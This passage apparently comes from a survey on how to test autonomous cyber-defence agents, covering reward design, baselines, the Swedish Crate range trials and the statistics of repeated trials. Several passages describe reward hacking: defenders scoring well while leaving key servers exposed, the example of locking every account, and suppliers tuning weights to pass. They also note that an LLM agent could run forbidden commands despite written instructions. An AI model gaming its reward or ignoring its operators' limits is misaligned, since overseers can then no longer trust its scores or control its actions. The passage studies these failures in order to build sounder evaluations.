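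Cyberwheel, the Oak Ridge environment, builds the defender's observations from detector output. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a Cyberwheel defender receives two yes-or-no values for each real machine, showing whether the detector has just raised an alert about that machine and whether it has ever raised one.

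The second value is a crude form of memory, which a defender needs because one alert is weak evidence. Suppose that, before any alert, the parts database has a 2% chance of being compromised. With the probabilities in the table, one alert raises the chance to about 25%. A second alert on the next turn raises it to about 84%, provided the machine's state hasn't changed and the two alerts are independent. An agent that sees only the latest alert can't distinguish one alert from two in a row. In practice, the same harmless report may set off both alerts, in which case the second adds almost no evidence.

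Many researchers neglect partial observability. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security. They found clear failures to deal with partial observability in 20 papers and lesser failures in another 20. In eight of those 40 papers, the researchers acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it. The usual remedies are to include several recent observations in the input or to use a neural network with internal memory.

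An observation can also leave out facts about the defender itself. In CAGE 4, the observation that the organisers documented doesn't show whether the agent is still busy with an earlier action. KEEP and H-MARL Expert use extra code to get this information. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, the defender lost a further 146 points per episode, although the simulator carried out the same actions. The whole loss came from the one-point penalty for each restore order, which the simulator applies even when it discards the order because the agent is busy.

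### Actions

Each action should correspond to something an operator can do. "Restore the parts database" is one entry in the agent's list of actions, but a technician has to save recent orders, find a clean copy, install it and check that the service starts. Splitting the action into these steps gives the agent more control but also far more combinations to explore. Hicks and colleagues suggest starting with coarse actions and adding detail gradually.

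The environment should also mask impossible actions, which means removing them from the agent's choices for that turn. The depot's defender shouldn't be able to inspect a machine that is offline or restore one that is already being rebuilt. Without masking, the agent wastes training time on choices that achieve nothing.

Some researchers also mask actions that are possible but look unwise, as the filter in HC-MARL does. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compares five defenders on an extension of CAGE 2. Two learned to choose from a subset of actions that depended on the signs of compromise. They learned faster than an ordinary PPO agent and allowed averages of 2 and 29 successful attacks on critical services per game, compared with 99 for PPO. A defender that only restored machines allowed 837, and one that only watched allowed 964. This kind of mask carries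 over its designers' mistakes. If the detector misses an intrusion, the mask may remove the action that would have stopped it.

An agent also needs to see what its actions achieve. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined the entries that came first and third in CAGE 2. About 56% of the winner's actions were attempts to remove an intruder from a machine, but attempts on machines where removal could work made up only 0.26% of its actions. Both agents also restored machines unnecessarily. In 65–70% of restores, the intruder had only ordinary user access, which a removal would have ended without a penalty.

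The agents still placed highly because they usually removed an intruder within one or two turns, and the reward function did not penalise unnecessary removals. On a real network, repeatedly stopping programs on healthy computers would interrupt their users.

### Time and turns

A POMDP proceeds in equal steps, but restoring a server can take an hour and blocking a connection takes a second. The length of a step also affects how far ahead the agent plans. If a step lasts one minute and γ is 0.99, a penalty an hour away counts for about 55% of an immediate one. A penalty at the end of the depot's 12-hour mission counts for less than 0.1%, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for it. If researchers shorten the step to ten seconds and keep γ at 0.99, a penalty an hour away counts for about 3%.

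One solution is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies it to honeypots, which are decoy machines that keep an intruder occupied. The intruder stays at each honeypot for a random length of time, and the defender makes a new decision only when the intruder moves. For the depot, researchers could discount each reward according to the minutes elapsed, so that a one-hour restore counts as an hour.

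If every training episode ends after 100 turns, the agent never encounters an intruder who waits for 1,000. Hicks and colleagues therefore want researchers to justify a fixed episode length rather than adopt it by default. They point to work by Hammar and Stadler in which the defender's only choice at each moment is whether to keep watching or to stop and intervene.

Real attackers also don't wait for the defender to finish. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, tested how much the order of moves matters. In the Yawning Titan simulator, with its machines in a line, they let the attacker go first, let the defender go first, or randomised the order so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row.

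They also changed how they counted compromised machines. Most environments count at the end of a turn, so they miss a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same turn. Their "ground truth score" is the larger of the counts during and at the end of the turn. On a network of 50 machines, defenders trained with the reward that did best in random order lost an average of 0.9 machines per turn when the attacker always went first, but 18 when the order was random. A defender trained and tested with a fixed turn order can therefore look far safer than it is.

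### Choosing the reward

Hicks and colleagues give a typical set of reward values: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose the depot's intruder can take the clerk's computer at the start of every turn but can't get from there to the two servers. The defender then moves, any restore finishes within the turn, and the environment counts compromised machines at the end of the turn.

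If the defender restores the computer, it loses 1 point that turn. If it waits, it loses 2 points and gains 0.1, for a net loss of 1.9. The choice is the same every turn, so discounting doesn't affect which policy is best. The table shows undiscounted totals for 100 turns under each of two penalties for restoring.

| Penalty for a restore | Restore every turn | Never restore | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
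| −1 | −100 | −190 | Restore every turn |
| −2 | −200 | −190 | Never restore |

Changing one number by a single point switches the defender from constantly rebuilding the computer to letting the intruder keep it for good. The commander would want neither policy. Constant rebuilding means no turn ends with a compromised machine, but the clerk can hardly use the computer. A competent administrator would close the intruder's way in, but the defender's list of actions doesn't include that.

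The right penalty also depends on the network. If the intruder could go on to both servers, a defender that gave up would eventually lose 5.9 points a turn, and restoring the clerk's computer every turn would be better even with a 2-point penalty each time. These values also treat all machines alike, so the defender loses no more points when the intruder takes the parts database than when it takes the clerk's computer.

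Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended job. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that locks every account. Designers sometimes change the environment to prevent this. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that CybORG rules out trivial strategies by giving the attacker permanent access to one user machine, which the defender can't restore. The defender therefore can't win by restoring the attacker's entry point every turn.

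#### A high score with the important servers exposed

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, show how far a defender's score can diverge from the quality of its defence. They used a version of CAGE 2 in which the defender loses 0.1 points a turn for most compromised machines, 1 point for a compromised server, 1 point for each restore and 10 points when the attacker disrupts a machine. They added a login server, a database and a web server, and deliberately left all three out of the reward.

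Against an attacker that targeted those three servers, a PPO defender scored −588, while a defender that only watched scored −3,199. But both got 0.61 on a separate measure of harm to the three servers, where lower is better, so the trained agent protected them no better than doing nothing. The researchers created the omission on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often real designers forget something important, only that the agent won't make up for it if they do.

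Mujtaba and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a bonus during training for actions that protected the chosen servers. The second left the trained policy alone and blended it with another policy that favoured those servers:

π = (1 − α) π_reward + α π_priority

The operator can change α between 0 and 1 without retraining. In one version, the software sets α to 1 when it detects that the attacker has hit an important server, and returns it to 0 afterwards. When the priority was data confidentiality, this version cut the harm from 0.61 to 0.28, though the original score worsened from −588 to −970. It also reacts only after the first damage.

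A defender can also score badly while doing useful work. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based defender for CAGE 4 that recovered more machines than KEEP, and 65.2% of its restores were justified, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. But it scored 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of penalties for restore orders, including orders the simulator discarded. When the researchers held each order until the agent was free, they found no clear difference between the two defenders' scores.

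#### Letting a language model set the values

Mukherjee and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to revise rewards that specialists had written for a defender that places decoys. Under the original rewards, the defender lost 20 points for each decoy it placed and none for waiting. The researchers asked for a more proactive defender, and the model's suggested version gave 20 points for each decoy and 2 more on later turns, and deducted 5 for waiting.

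They report that rewards designed this way can produce effective defences against several kinds of attacker. But the revised values reward an agent for placing decoys even when nobody is attacking, so its score can't be compared with the original agent's. A rise in score during training may only mean that the agent has learned to place more decoys.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A dense reward gives the agent points on almost every turn, for many states and actions. A sparse reward gives points only in a few situations that matter. Bates and colleagues trained defenders with five reward functions and compared them by their ground truth score, the average number of machines compromised per turn. They ran the experiments in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, the corrected and faster version of CAGE 2. For each setting, they trained 25 defenders separately and tested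 each one in 1,000 episodes of 100 turns.

The table shows the results for PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and orders of play, for defenders that could also place decoys. "Worst 5%" is the average of the worst 5% of results. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Reward | When the agent gains or loses points | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
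|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 when the network is clean | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | −1 only when the attacker has won | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive and negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Simple dense | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Complex dense | Penalties for compromised machines and for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

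The attacker has won in Yawning Titan when it has compromised every machine, and in MiniCAGE when it has disrupted the operational server. A MiniCAGE network counts as clean if the attacker holds only its permanent foothold among the user machines.

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for a clean network were clearly better, both on average and in the worst cases. Bates and colleagues tested whether this was just because those rewards use positive numbers. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward on a ten-machine network, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other network −1, and the results hardly changed in most settings. Their earlier, smaller study, *Less is more?* (2025), also favoured rewards for a clean network.

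They suspect that the standard CAGE 2 reward leads agents to restore the wrong machines. Restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving a user machine compromised for ten turns, so restoring servers seems better. But the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers. Defenders trained with the standard reward restored user machines about 16 times per episode and enterprise machines 57 times. Those trained with the sparse positive reward restored user machines 63 times and enterprise machines 3 times, and the attacker gained high-level access to enterprise machines far less often.

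The MiniCAGE results are less favourable to sparse rewards than the averages suggest, because the differences in the average are small and the worst cases were worse than with the standard reward. The attacker disrupted the operational server, its final target, an average of 0.03 times per episode with the standard reward, 0.28 times with the sparse positive reward and 2.56 times with the combined sparse reward. For a mission that depends on that server, the standard reward did better. Bates and colleagues think more tuning might fix the problem. They also suggest that the standard reward may protect the target by sacrificing the machines around it, which they consider unacceptable on a real network.

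They also found that sparse rewards can lead to fewer disruptive restores, even without a penalty for them. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored 66 machines per episode and the standard agents 86. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with either reward for a clean network restored a machine on all 100 turns, as the first policy in the depot example does. Agents with the complex dense reward, which penalised restores, still made 81. Yawning Titan doesn't model the users whom these restores might disrupt, so although its results show which rewards keep machines clean, they can't tell us which would keep a depot working.

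#### The case for dense rewards

Designers use dense rewards because agents learn by trial and error, and an agent that is rarely rewarded has little to learn from. A defender rewarded only at the end of a successful 12-hour mission may fail thousands of missions without learning which actions helped.

The sparse negative reward has one form of this problem, because the attacker wins less often as the defender improves, leaving the defender with fewer penalties to learn from. This reward had the worst average in both environments. The rewards for a clean network avoid the problem because each episode starts with the network clean or nearly clean, so the defender collects points from the start. That advantage could disappear on a large network where at least one machine is almost always infected.

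Even the better sparse rewards were unreliable in the hardest setting, with 50 machines and a random order of play. The best defender trained with the sparse positive reward lost 0.94 machines per turn, but the average was 27. Training could therefore produce a very good policy, but most runs probably did not. The best defenders trained with dense rewards still lost about 27 machines per turn.

Mujtaba and colleagues found a similar weakness in their training bonus. When the network grew from its original 16 machines to 46, the share of turns on which agents chose protective actions fell from 90% to 55% with the larger bonus for confidentiality, and from 53% to 5% with a smaller one. They suggest that the bonus became too rare or too diluted as the network grew. Harm rose much less than the fall in protective actions would imply. At 46 machines, it was 0.32 with the larger bonus and 0.36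 with the smaller one, compared with 0.59 for ordinary PPO.

Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards where the agent can reach them often enough, and suggest training on small networks before moving to larger ones. For the depot, researchers could give 1 point for every turn in which the clerk completes enough parts requests and the intruder doesn't control the database. An agent that rebuilt the clerk's computer all day would earn no points. But an agent could earn full points while leaving an intruder on that computer, as long as the work continued. A commander might accept that for 12 hours but not for a month. Nobody appears to have tested such a reward on a realistic network, so researchers should compare it with a dense one before relying on it.

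### What also applies to LLM agents

An LLM agent is usually trained before it is used at the depot, so researchers don't need to set a reward or a discount factor for it. They still have to decide what it observes, what it can do and how time passes.

A text description of the network can give the model information that a real defender would not have, just as a list of numbers can. If the description includes the simulator's true state, the agent will seem better at investigating than it is. The agent also needs a record of earlier alerts, either in its prompt or through a tool that searches the logs.

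The defender's tools take the place of the action list. Castro and colleagues' agents had to choose from the fixed actions in CAGE 4, but an agent with a command line can try almost anything. The software that runs its commands should therefore block forbidden ones, because the agent could still run them despite a written instruction. The simulator's timing also matters, because pausing while the model reasons gives the defender an advantage it won't have against a real attacker.

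Instructions guide an agent's behaviour much as a reward does, and they can go wrong in similar ways. Castro and colleagues suspect that their best model favoured decoys because its instructions included a warning that rebuilding disrupts users. That warning may have had the same effect as an excessive restore penalty. A commander can change an instruction in a minute without retraining the model, but an instruction doesn't set an exact trade-off between lost hours of work and compromised servers. If developers later train the model by reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, they still have to choose a reward. Either way, testers need a measure of success separate from the agent's instructions or reward, such as the number of correct parts requests the clerk completes.

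## Running repeated trials and reading the results

The number of parts requests a clerk completes is a fair measure of a defender, but an unlucky intruder or an unusually busy clerk may skew the count in a single trial. Researchers therefore have to repeat the trial and interpret the spread of results. In the most detailed public example, a team in Sweden tested four programs and five people on a network much like the depot's.

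### The Swedish range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Crate, a cyber range that belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) and has hosted national and military exercises since 2008. The researchers used it to build a fictional system called AIR-DELIVERY-SYSTEM24, which tracks maintenance, buys spare parts, and stores costs and salaries. The system has 37 virtual machines, most running Windows, in four zones behind one firewall. One zone holds the monitoring equipment and was off limits to both the attacker and the defenders. The similar experiments the researchers found all used fewer than ten machines.

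FOI's attack tool, Lore, acted as the intruder. It chooses its actions using both learned models and written rules, and the team ran it in two settings. The "guided" attacker targeted only machines on the quickest route to the payroll server. The "exploratory" attacker picked its targets more randomly and had more actions available. Each trial lasted two hours, roughly the time Lore needed to reach its goals when nobody interfered.

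In some trials, simulated users sent mail, opened files and visited internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines to run commands. This activity set off false alerts. Every 30 seconds, a program checked the monitoring system for new alerts and translated them into possible signs of attack on particular machines. Each possible sign had an average 1.7% chance of appearing falsely at each check without users, and 3.3% with them.

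The defender could wait, switch off a machine, or block a machine's traffic to and from other zones. It had no command to switch a machine back on, so a machine switched off by mistake in the first minute stayed off for the rest of the trial.

#### What the defenders lost points for

An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), meaning how much it mattered to keep the machine's data secret, its data correct, and the machine in service. A defender's cost for each minute was:

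cost = Σ (C + I) for compromised machines + Σ A for machines switched off + ½ Σ A for blocked machines

A machine counted as compromised once Lore had run a command on it with administrator rights. The researchers determined this from Lore's log, which the defenders never saw. Each trial's score was its total cost with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero were better.

An office computer had ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The defender lost 7 points for each minute the attacker controlled it, 5 for each minute it was switched off, and 2.5 for each minute it was blocked. If no other machine were at stake, switching it off in advance would reduce the expected loss only when the attacker had more than a 71% chance of taking it. For a web server, with ratings of 1, 4 and 2, the threshold was 40%. The defender lost 4 points a minute whether a file server was taken or switched off, so switching one off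 never helped unless it also protected other machines. These ratings therefore favoured a defender that acted rarely and was usually right.

#### Four programs and five people

The first program did nothing. The second used a heuristic, a simple written rule that applied a defence to any machine with a sign of attack. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, for 2 million steps each. One trained on perfectly accurate alerts and the other on noisy alerts, with a 1% chance that each sign would appear falsely and a 1% chance that a real one would be missing.

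Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same job. Three faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one, always with simulated users present. All five read the monitoring system's dashboard and sent the same two commands through a web form.

The results come from 134 trials, about 30 for each program. The team collected them between 1 April and 10 May 2026, according to the published data, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026). Before each trial, the range restored every machine from a snapshot and gave the network half an hour to settle. A new trial started every three hours, day and night.

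### What each defender lost

The table shows average results for the trials with users present.

| Attacker | Defender | Score | Points lost to the attack | Points lost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Doing nothing | −2,883 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Guided | Heuristic | −9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Guided | Learned, accurate alerts | −13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Guided | Learned, noisy alerts | −5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
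| Guided | People | −2,956 | 2,141 | 815 |
| Exploratory | Doing nothing | −10,875 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Exploratory | Heuristic | −12,157 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Exploratory | Learned, accurate alerts | −14,270 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Exploratory | Learned, noisy alerts | −8,597 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Exploratory | People | −2,875 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

All three active programs did more damage than the attacker they were fighting. The agent trained on accurate alerts did the most. Against the guided attacker, its own defensive actions lost it 11,770 points, equivalent to keeping nearly 20 office computers switched off for the full two hours, though the network has only 16. Every alert in its training had meant a real attack, so training gave it no incentive to discount any.

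Training on noisy alerts reduced these losses by 65% against the guided attacker and by 55% against the exploratory one. The agent trained this way chose to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the other learned agent. Because of this caution, it sometimes let the exploratory attacker into the office computers, and its losses to that attack were two-thirds higher. It was still the best of the three active programs against both attackers, even though false alerts were about three times as frequent on the range as in its training.

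Nyberg and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the learned agents were "overall more efficient" than the heuristic, but their figures support this for only one of the two agents. The agent trained on accurate alerts scored worse than the heuristic against both attackers, with and without users.

People handled false alerts best. They rarely switched off a machine without good reason, and they lost about a fifth as many points through their own defensive actions as the better of the two learned agents did. However, they lost more points to the guided attacker than any of the active programs did.

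Five people are a small group, and the comparison was not quite equal. The participants could read the original log entries, while the programs received a translation that reduced them to 11 kinds of attack sign. Because of a technical mistake, the programs never received one further sign, a connection to another zone. The participants also knew that they had a network to defend for two hours, whereas an analyst on a real night shift may have seen nothing but false alerts for weeks. An attack that takes two hours is slow enough for a person to follow, so the result shows little about how people would manage against dozens of intrusions at once.

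#### Why doing nothing came first

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored best on average. This attacker took few valuable machines, so an idle defender lost only about 24 points a minute. A defender that wrongly switched off five office computers at the start would lose 3,000 points, more than an idle defender lost over the whole attack. The order was the same in trials without users, where doing nothing scored −2,904 and the better of the learned agents scored −3,214.

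Doing nothing beat the average score of the three people who faced the guided attacker by only 73 points. Those people scored −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497, so one of them did clearly better than doing nothing, and a different group of three could easily have beaten it on average.

Two nearly equal totals can also come from very different outcomes. At the depot, doing nothing would leave an intruder in control of several servers while the clerks worked normally. Human defenders would have removed some of that control but interrupted some of the work. A commander worried about theft would prefer the human defence, while one with a convoy leaving in an hour would prefer to do nothing. Neither could choose from the totals, so testers should always report the harm from the attack and the harm from the defence separately. The resilience formula combines the two in the same way, so its results need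 the same breakdown.

Hicks and colleagues also want evaluators to report how often the attacker hits machines, which machines it hits, and where on the network the defender acts most.

### How the weighting decides the winner

The scores weight one point of attack cost the same as one point of availability cost, but an organisation with more secrets to protect might choose a different weighting. The table of results contains all the data needed to work out how much the weighting matters.

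Suppose the attack cost counts w times as much as before. A defender then beats doing nothing when w × (its attack cost) + (its defence cost) is less than w × (the attack cost of doing nothing). Rearranged, this gives the break-even weight:

w = defence cost / (attack cost of doing nothing − attack cost with the defender)

For the better learned agent against the exploratory attacker, w = 5,565 / (10,875 − 3,032) = 0.71. Against the guided attacker, w = 4,157 / (2,883 − 1,655) = 3.4.

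| Defender | Break-even weight, exploratory attacker | Break-even weight, guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Learned, noisy alerts | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| Heuristic | 1.15 | 5.7 |
| Learned, accurate alerts | 1.37 | 8.1 |

The study gives the attack penalty a weight of 1. At that weight, the better learned agent is worth using against the exploratory attacker, and it still would be if the weight were almost 30% lower. It would be worth using against the guided attacker only if an organisation counted each minute of a compromised office computer as about 24 points instead of 7, while still counting a minute without that computer as 5.

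Nyberg and colleagues give a much lower figure for the guided attacker, saying that attacks would have to cost roughly 30% more. That is close to the result for the trials without users, where the break-even weight is 1.25, but in the trials with users the attack cost has to rise by about 240%. Their discussion of the weighting is also hard to follow because they use α in opposite senses. In their formula a higher α puts more weight on the defence cost, but they explain it as putting more weight on the attack.

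These break-even weights apply only to the agents as they were trained. An agent trained with a higher penalty for attacks would probably act more readily, and its break-even weights would have to be recalculated from new trials.

A commander also doesn't know which attacker will come. At the study's own weight, the better of the learned agents scores 2,278 points more than doing nothing against an exploratory attacker, but 2,929 fewer against a guided one. It is therefore a better choice than doing nothing only if the chance of an exploratory attacker is above 56%.

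That calculation assumes an attack is under way, as in every scored trial. On most days a real network is not under serious attack, and doing nothing then does no harm, while an active defender keeps reacting to false alerts. The Swedish results allow a rough estimate of this harm. Against the guided attacker, the better learned agent lost 4,157 points to its own defence with users present and 1,541 without them, so the users' harmless activity accounts for about 2,600 points. If users caused the same losses when there was no attack, the agent would do nearly as much harm in two hours as the guided attacker does when nobody resists. The team recorded some periods without an attacker to measure false alerts, but ran no defender during them. A test of readiness should include trials with the defender switched on and no attacker.

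### Baselines and broken tests

The do-nothing baseline also exposed a serious error in the Swedish experiment. For several rounds, technical faults left Lore almost inactive. The team was running only the heuristic and learned agents at the time, and assumed that these agents were blocking the attack. The researchers discovered the problem when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing, which scored extremely well because Lore was barely attacking. From then on, they ran Lore without a defender at midnight every day to confirm that its attacks still worked.

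Without that check, the team might have published an excellent result for all of its defenders. Other faults were easier to notice. At first, the simulated users could turn machines on, so they kept reversing the defender's shutdowns. The command that blocked a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer see activity on it. The team corrected both faults, and *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* marks the affected episodes so that other researchers can exclude them.

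How doing nothing compares with active defence depends on the test. On the standard CAGE 4 network, Rice and colleagues measured a score of −6,592.68 for doing nothing, against about −130 for the best defender that outsiders can run. Almost any sensible defender beats doing nothing on that network because the simulated attacker does so much damage when unopposed. On the Swedish range, doing nothing was hard to beat because the attacker did less damage and shutdowns were heavily penalised. A defender's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also publish the do-nothing score for the same network and attacker.

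McFadden and colleagues recommend a further baseline that picks its actions at random. It has the same information and commands as the trained agent, so any difference in performance comes from what the agent learned. If the random defender does almost as well, the commands themselves are powerful and the training has added little. In 15 of the 66 papers McFadden and colleagues reviewed, the researchers did not clearly show that their agent improved on what its environment already made possible.

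At the depot, four comparisons would be enough for most purposes: doing nothing, acting at random, the playbook already in use, and the people who do the job now. The playbook is the most useful comparison for deciding whether to buy the new software, since the depot would keep using the playbook if it rejected the software. The human comparison is the hardest to repeat, because each trial takes two hours of a specialist's time and can't be run overnight.

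### Telling a real difference from luck

A confidence interval shows how far an average might be from the true value because of chance. For n trials with an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% interval is:

m ± t × s / √n

The multiplier t depends on the number of trials. It is about 2.4 for eight trials and falls towards 2 as the number grows.

The Swedish study gives standard deviations but not intervals. An even split of its 134 trials would give about eight for each combination of defender, attacker and presence or absence of users. The better learned agent averaged −5,812 against the guided attacker, with a standard deviation of 694. With eight trials, that gives an interval of about −6,400 to −5,200. Doing nothing scored −2,883, far above that range, so the agent was almost certainly worse than doing nothing in this setting.

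Against the exploratory attacker, the same agent averaged −8,597 with a standard deviation of 4,745. It kept the attacker out of the office computers in some trials but not in others. The interval runs from about −12,600 to −4,600, which includes the −10,875 for doing nothing. The agent's advantage in this setting is therefore much less certain than its disadvantage against the guided attacker, although the averages alone make the two look about equally well established.

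Simulators allow far more trials, but chance can still produce an apparent winner. The CAGE 4 defender KEEP assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one at random. Rice and colleagues tested the same trained copy of KEEP four times on the same 100 starting conditions, changing only the random numbers used to choose its actions. The average scores differed by up to 14.9 points. In one pairing, one run outscored the other in 66 of 100 episodes, a difference that would be statistically significant under a standard test.

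About 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes came from its own random choices and their consequences, and the rest came from differences in the starting conditions. Teams that record the random seed for the network but not for the defender, as the challenge's official test script does, therefore leave out the more important seed.

The way an agent turns probabilities into actions matters even more. When Rice and colleagues had KEEP always take its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552 on the same starting conditions. An armed force might well prefer that setting because it makes the software predictable, but the defender would then perform about three times as badly as the one in the published results. Testers therefore have to run the software with exactly the settings it will have in service.

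#### Repeating the training

Repeated trials of one trained agent can't show how good its training method is, because retraining can produce a much better or worse agent, as it did with KEEP.

The Swedish data contain only one trained policy for each of the two learned agents. The evidence for the benefit of noisy alerts is therefore a comparison between two individual agents, and some of the difference could be luck in training. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, since the difference is large, appears against both attackers, and has an obvious cause. But the 65% figure could change a good deal if the team trained five agents of each kind.

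Thin evidence is normal in this field. McFadden and colleagues found that two-thirds of the papers they reviewed paid too little attention to variation between training runs. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Researchers also have to train for long enough. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without the extra code that checks whether an agent is still busy, using four random starting points. After 100 rounds of training, the version without the check was ahead every time, by between 454 and 1,654 points. By 200 rounds it was behind every time, and it stayed behind until the comparison ended at 400 rounds. A team that stopped at 100 rounds would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though all four starting points gave the same result. A graph of the score during training helps readers judge whether it has levelled off, but 47 of the papers in McFadden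 and colleagues' review did not fully demonstrate that it had.

How to divide a limited number of trials depends on the decision. A research agency choosing between two training methods should train several agents with each method and give each agent a few trials. A depot about to install a particular agent should run all its trials on that agent.

### How many trials can rule out failure

An average is the wrong measure if a single failure would be serious. Suppose a trial fails if the depot falls below the commander's minimum of 20 parts requests an hour, and the defender completes 30 trials without a failure. A defender that fails 10% of the time would do the same about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10%, but not one of 9%.

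If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out p once that chance falls below 5%. As an approximation, n clean trials rule out failure rates above 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Hours at 2.5 hours per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 148 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

Each trial takes 2.5 hours, made up of the Swedish team's two-hour attack and half an hour for the network to settle. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, testers would need about 300 trials, or 750 hours, which would take a month of continuous running on one copy of the network. Ten copies could finish in a little over three days. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take more than ten months on one copy, and if the software were updated during that time, the earlier trials might no longer count.

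These numbers assume that the defender never fails. If it fails once, testers need about 475 trials in total to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The Swedish team ran about 30 trials per program, enough to compare average costs but too few to show that any program was reliable. With only eight trials in each setting, even a perfect record would be consistent with a failure rate of about 30% in that setting.

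A simulator could run 3,000 trials in minutes, but clean runs in a simulator can't replace clean runs on real software. The calculation applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Three hundred clean runs against the guided attacker would not rule out frequent failure against the exploratory one.

### Setting the pass mark before the trials

In the Swedish study, the verdict on the better learned agent depends on the weight given to attack cost. At 0.6 times the study's weight, the agent fails against both attackers. At the study's weight it passes against one, and at 3.5 times that weight it passes against both. A supplier who chose the weight after seeing the results could therefore pick one that favoured its product.

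Hicks and colleagues want researchers to set the criteria for success before they design anything. For the depot, the commander and the testers might agree in writing that the defender passes if it completes 300 trials, drawn from a stated range of attackers and busy periods, without letting the supply of parts fall below 20 requests an hour. They could also require that it lose, say, no more than ten requests in 12 hours during quiet trials. A defender that shuts everything down at the first alert would fail this second condition even if it kept every intruder out.

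The agreement should also fix the number of trials. Testers will pass too many bad defenders if they stop as soon as the results look good, or if they let a supplier submit one version after another until one passes. A defender that fails 10% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 29 trials in a row. If a supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one does so is 38%. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on new trials and ignore the results that led to its selection.

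Testers also need a rule for discarding trials. It is reasonable to leave out a trial in which the range broke down or the attack tool crashed. But if testers look for such faults only after the defender fails, they will gradually remove its failures from the record. They can avoid this by checking every trial for the same faults and publishing the discarded trials.

Rice and colleagues followed a similar principle when they lacked the resources to continue all of their training runs. They chose which to continue by list order, before reading the latest scores of three of the four. These runs produced the three retrained versions of KEEP, only one of which matched the published score. If they had continued only the most promising run, they might have reported that the training method reliably reproduced that score.

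## Checking whether results hold on other networks and against other attackers

Three hundred clean trials would show only that a defender can cope with one network, one set of users and the attackers in those trials. By next month the depot may have new laptops and different software, and may face a different intruder. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the 2023 study written with the Turing Institute, therefore lists transferability among its requirements, meaning that a defender has to work on real networks that don't exactly match the one it trained on.

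Many published tests don check whether results hold on other networks or against other attackers. Researchers often train and test an agent on the same network, which Nyberg and colleagues call "singleton" testing. This can confirm that the training worked, but an agent could pass by memorising which machine the attacker always visits third. An agent may also rely on a quirk of the simulator, as some of CybORG's attacking agents did, or it may have learned to beat only one scripted opponent. These agents can get the same score as a skilled defender, so researchers have to examine what an agent does or change the test conditions to tell them apart.

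### What two leading CAGE 2 defenders had learned

Claypoole and colleagues studied the behaviour of the CAGE 2 entries that came first and third, from Cardiff University and a team called Mindrake. They ran each entry's public code for 9,000 episodes. Before every move by the defender, they recorded the true state of the 12 machines open to attack, so they could work out what most actions had changed. The two entries finished in the same order as in the contest, although the team couldn't reproduce the official scores exactly.

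Mindrake's defender had learned to rely on decoys, while Cardiff's mostly inspected machines and made its many ineffective removals. The pattern of break-ins was similar against both. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have given the intruder full control of a machine straight away, but they often led to more break-ins with ordinary user access.

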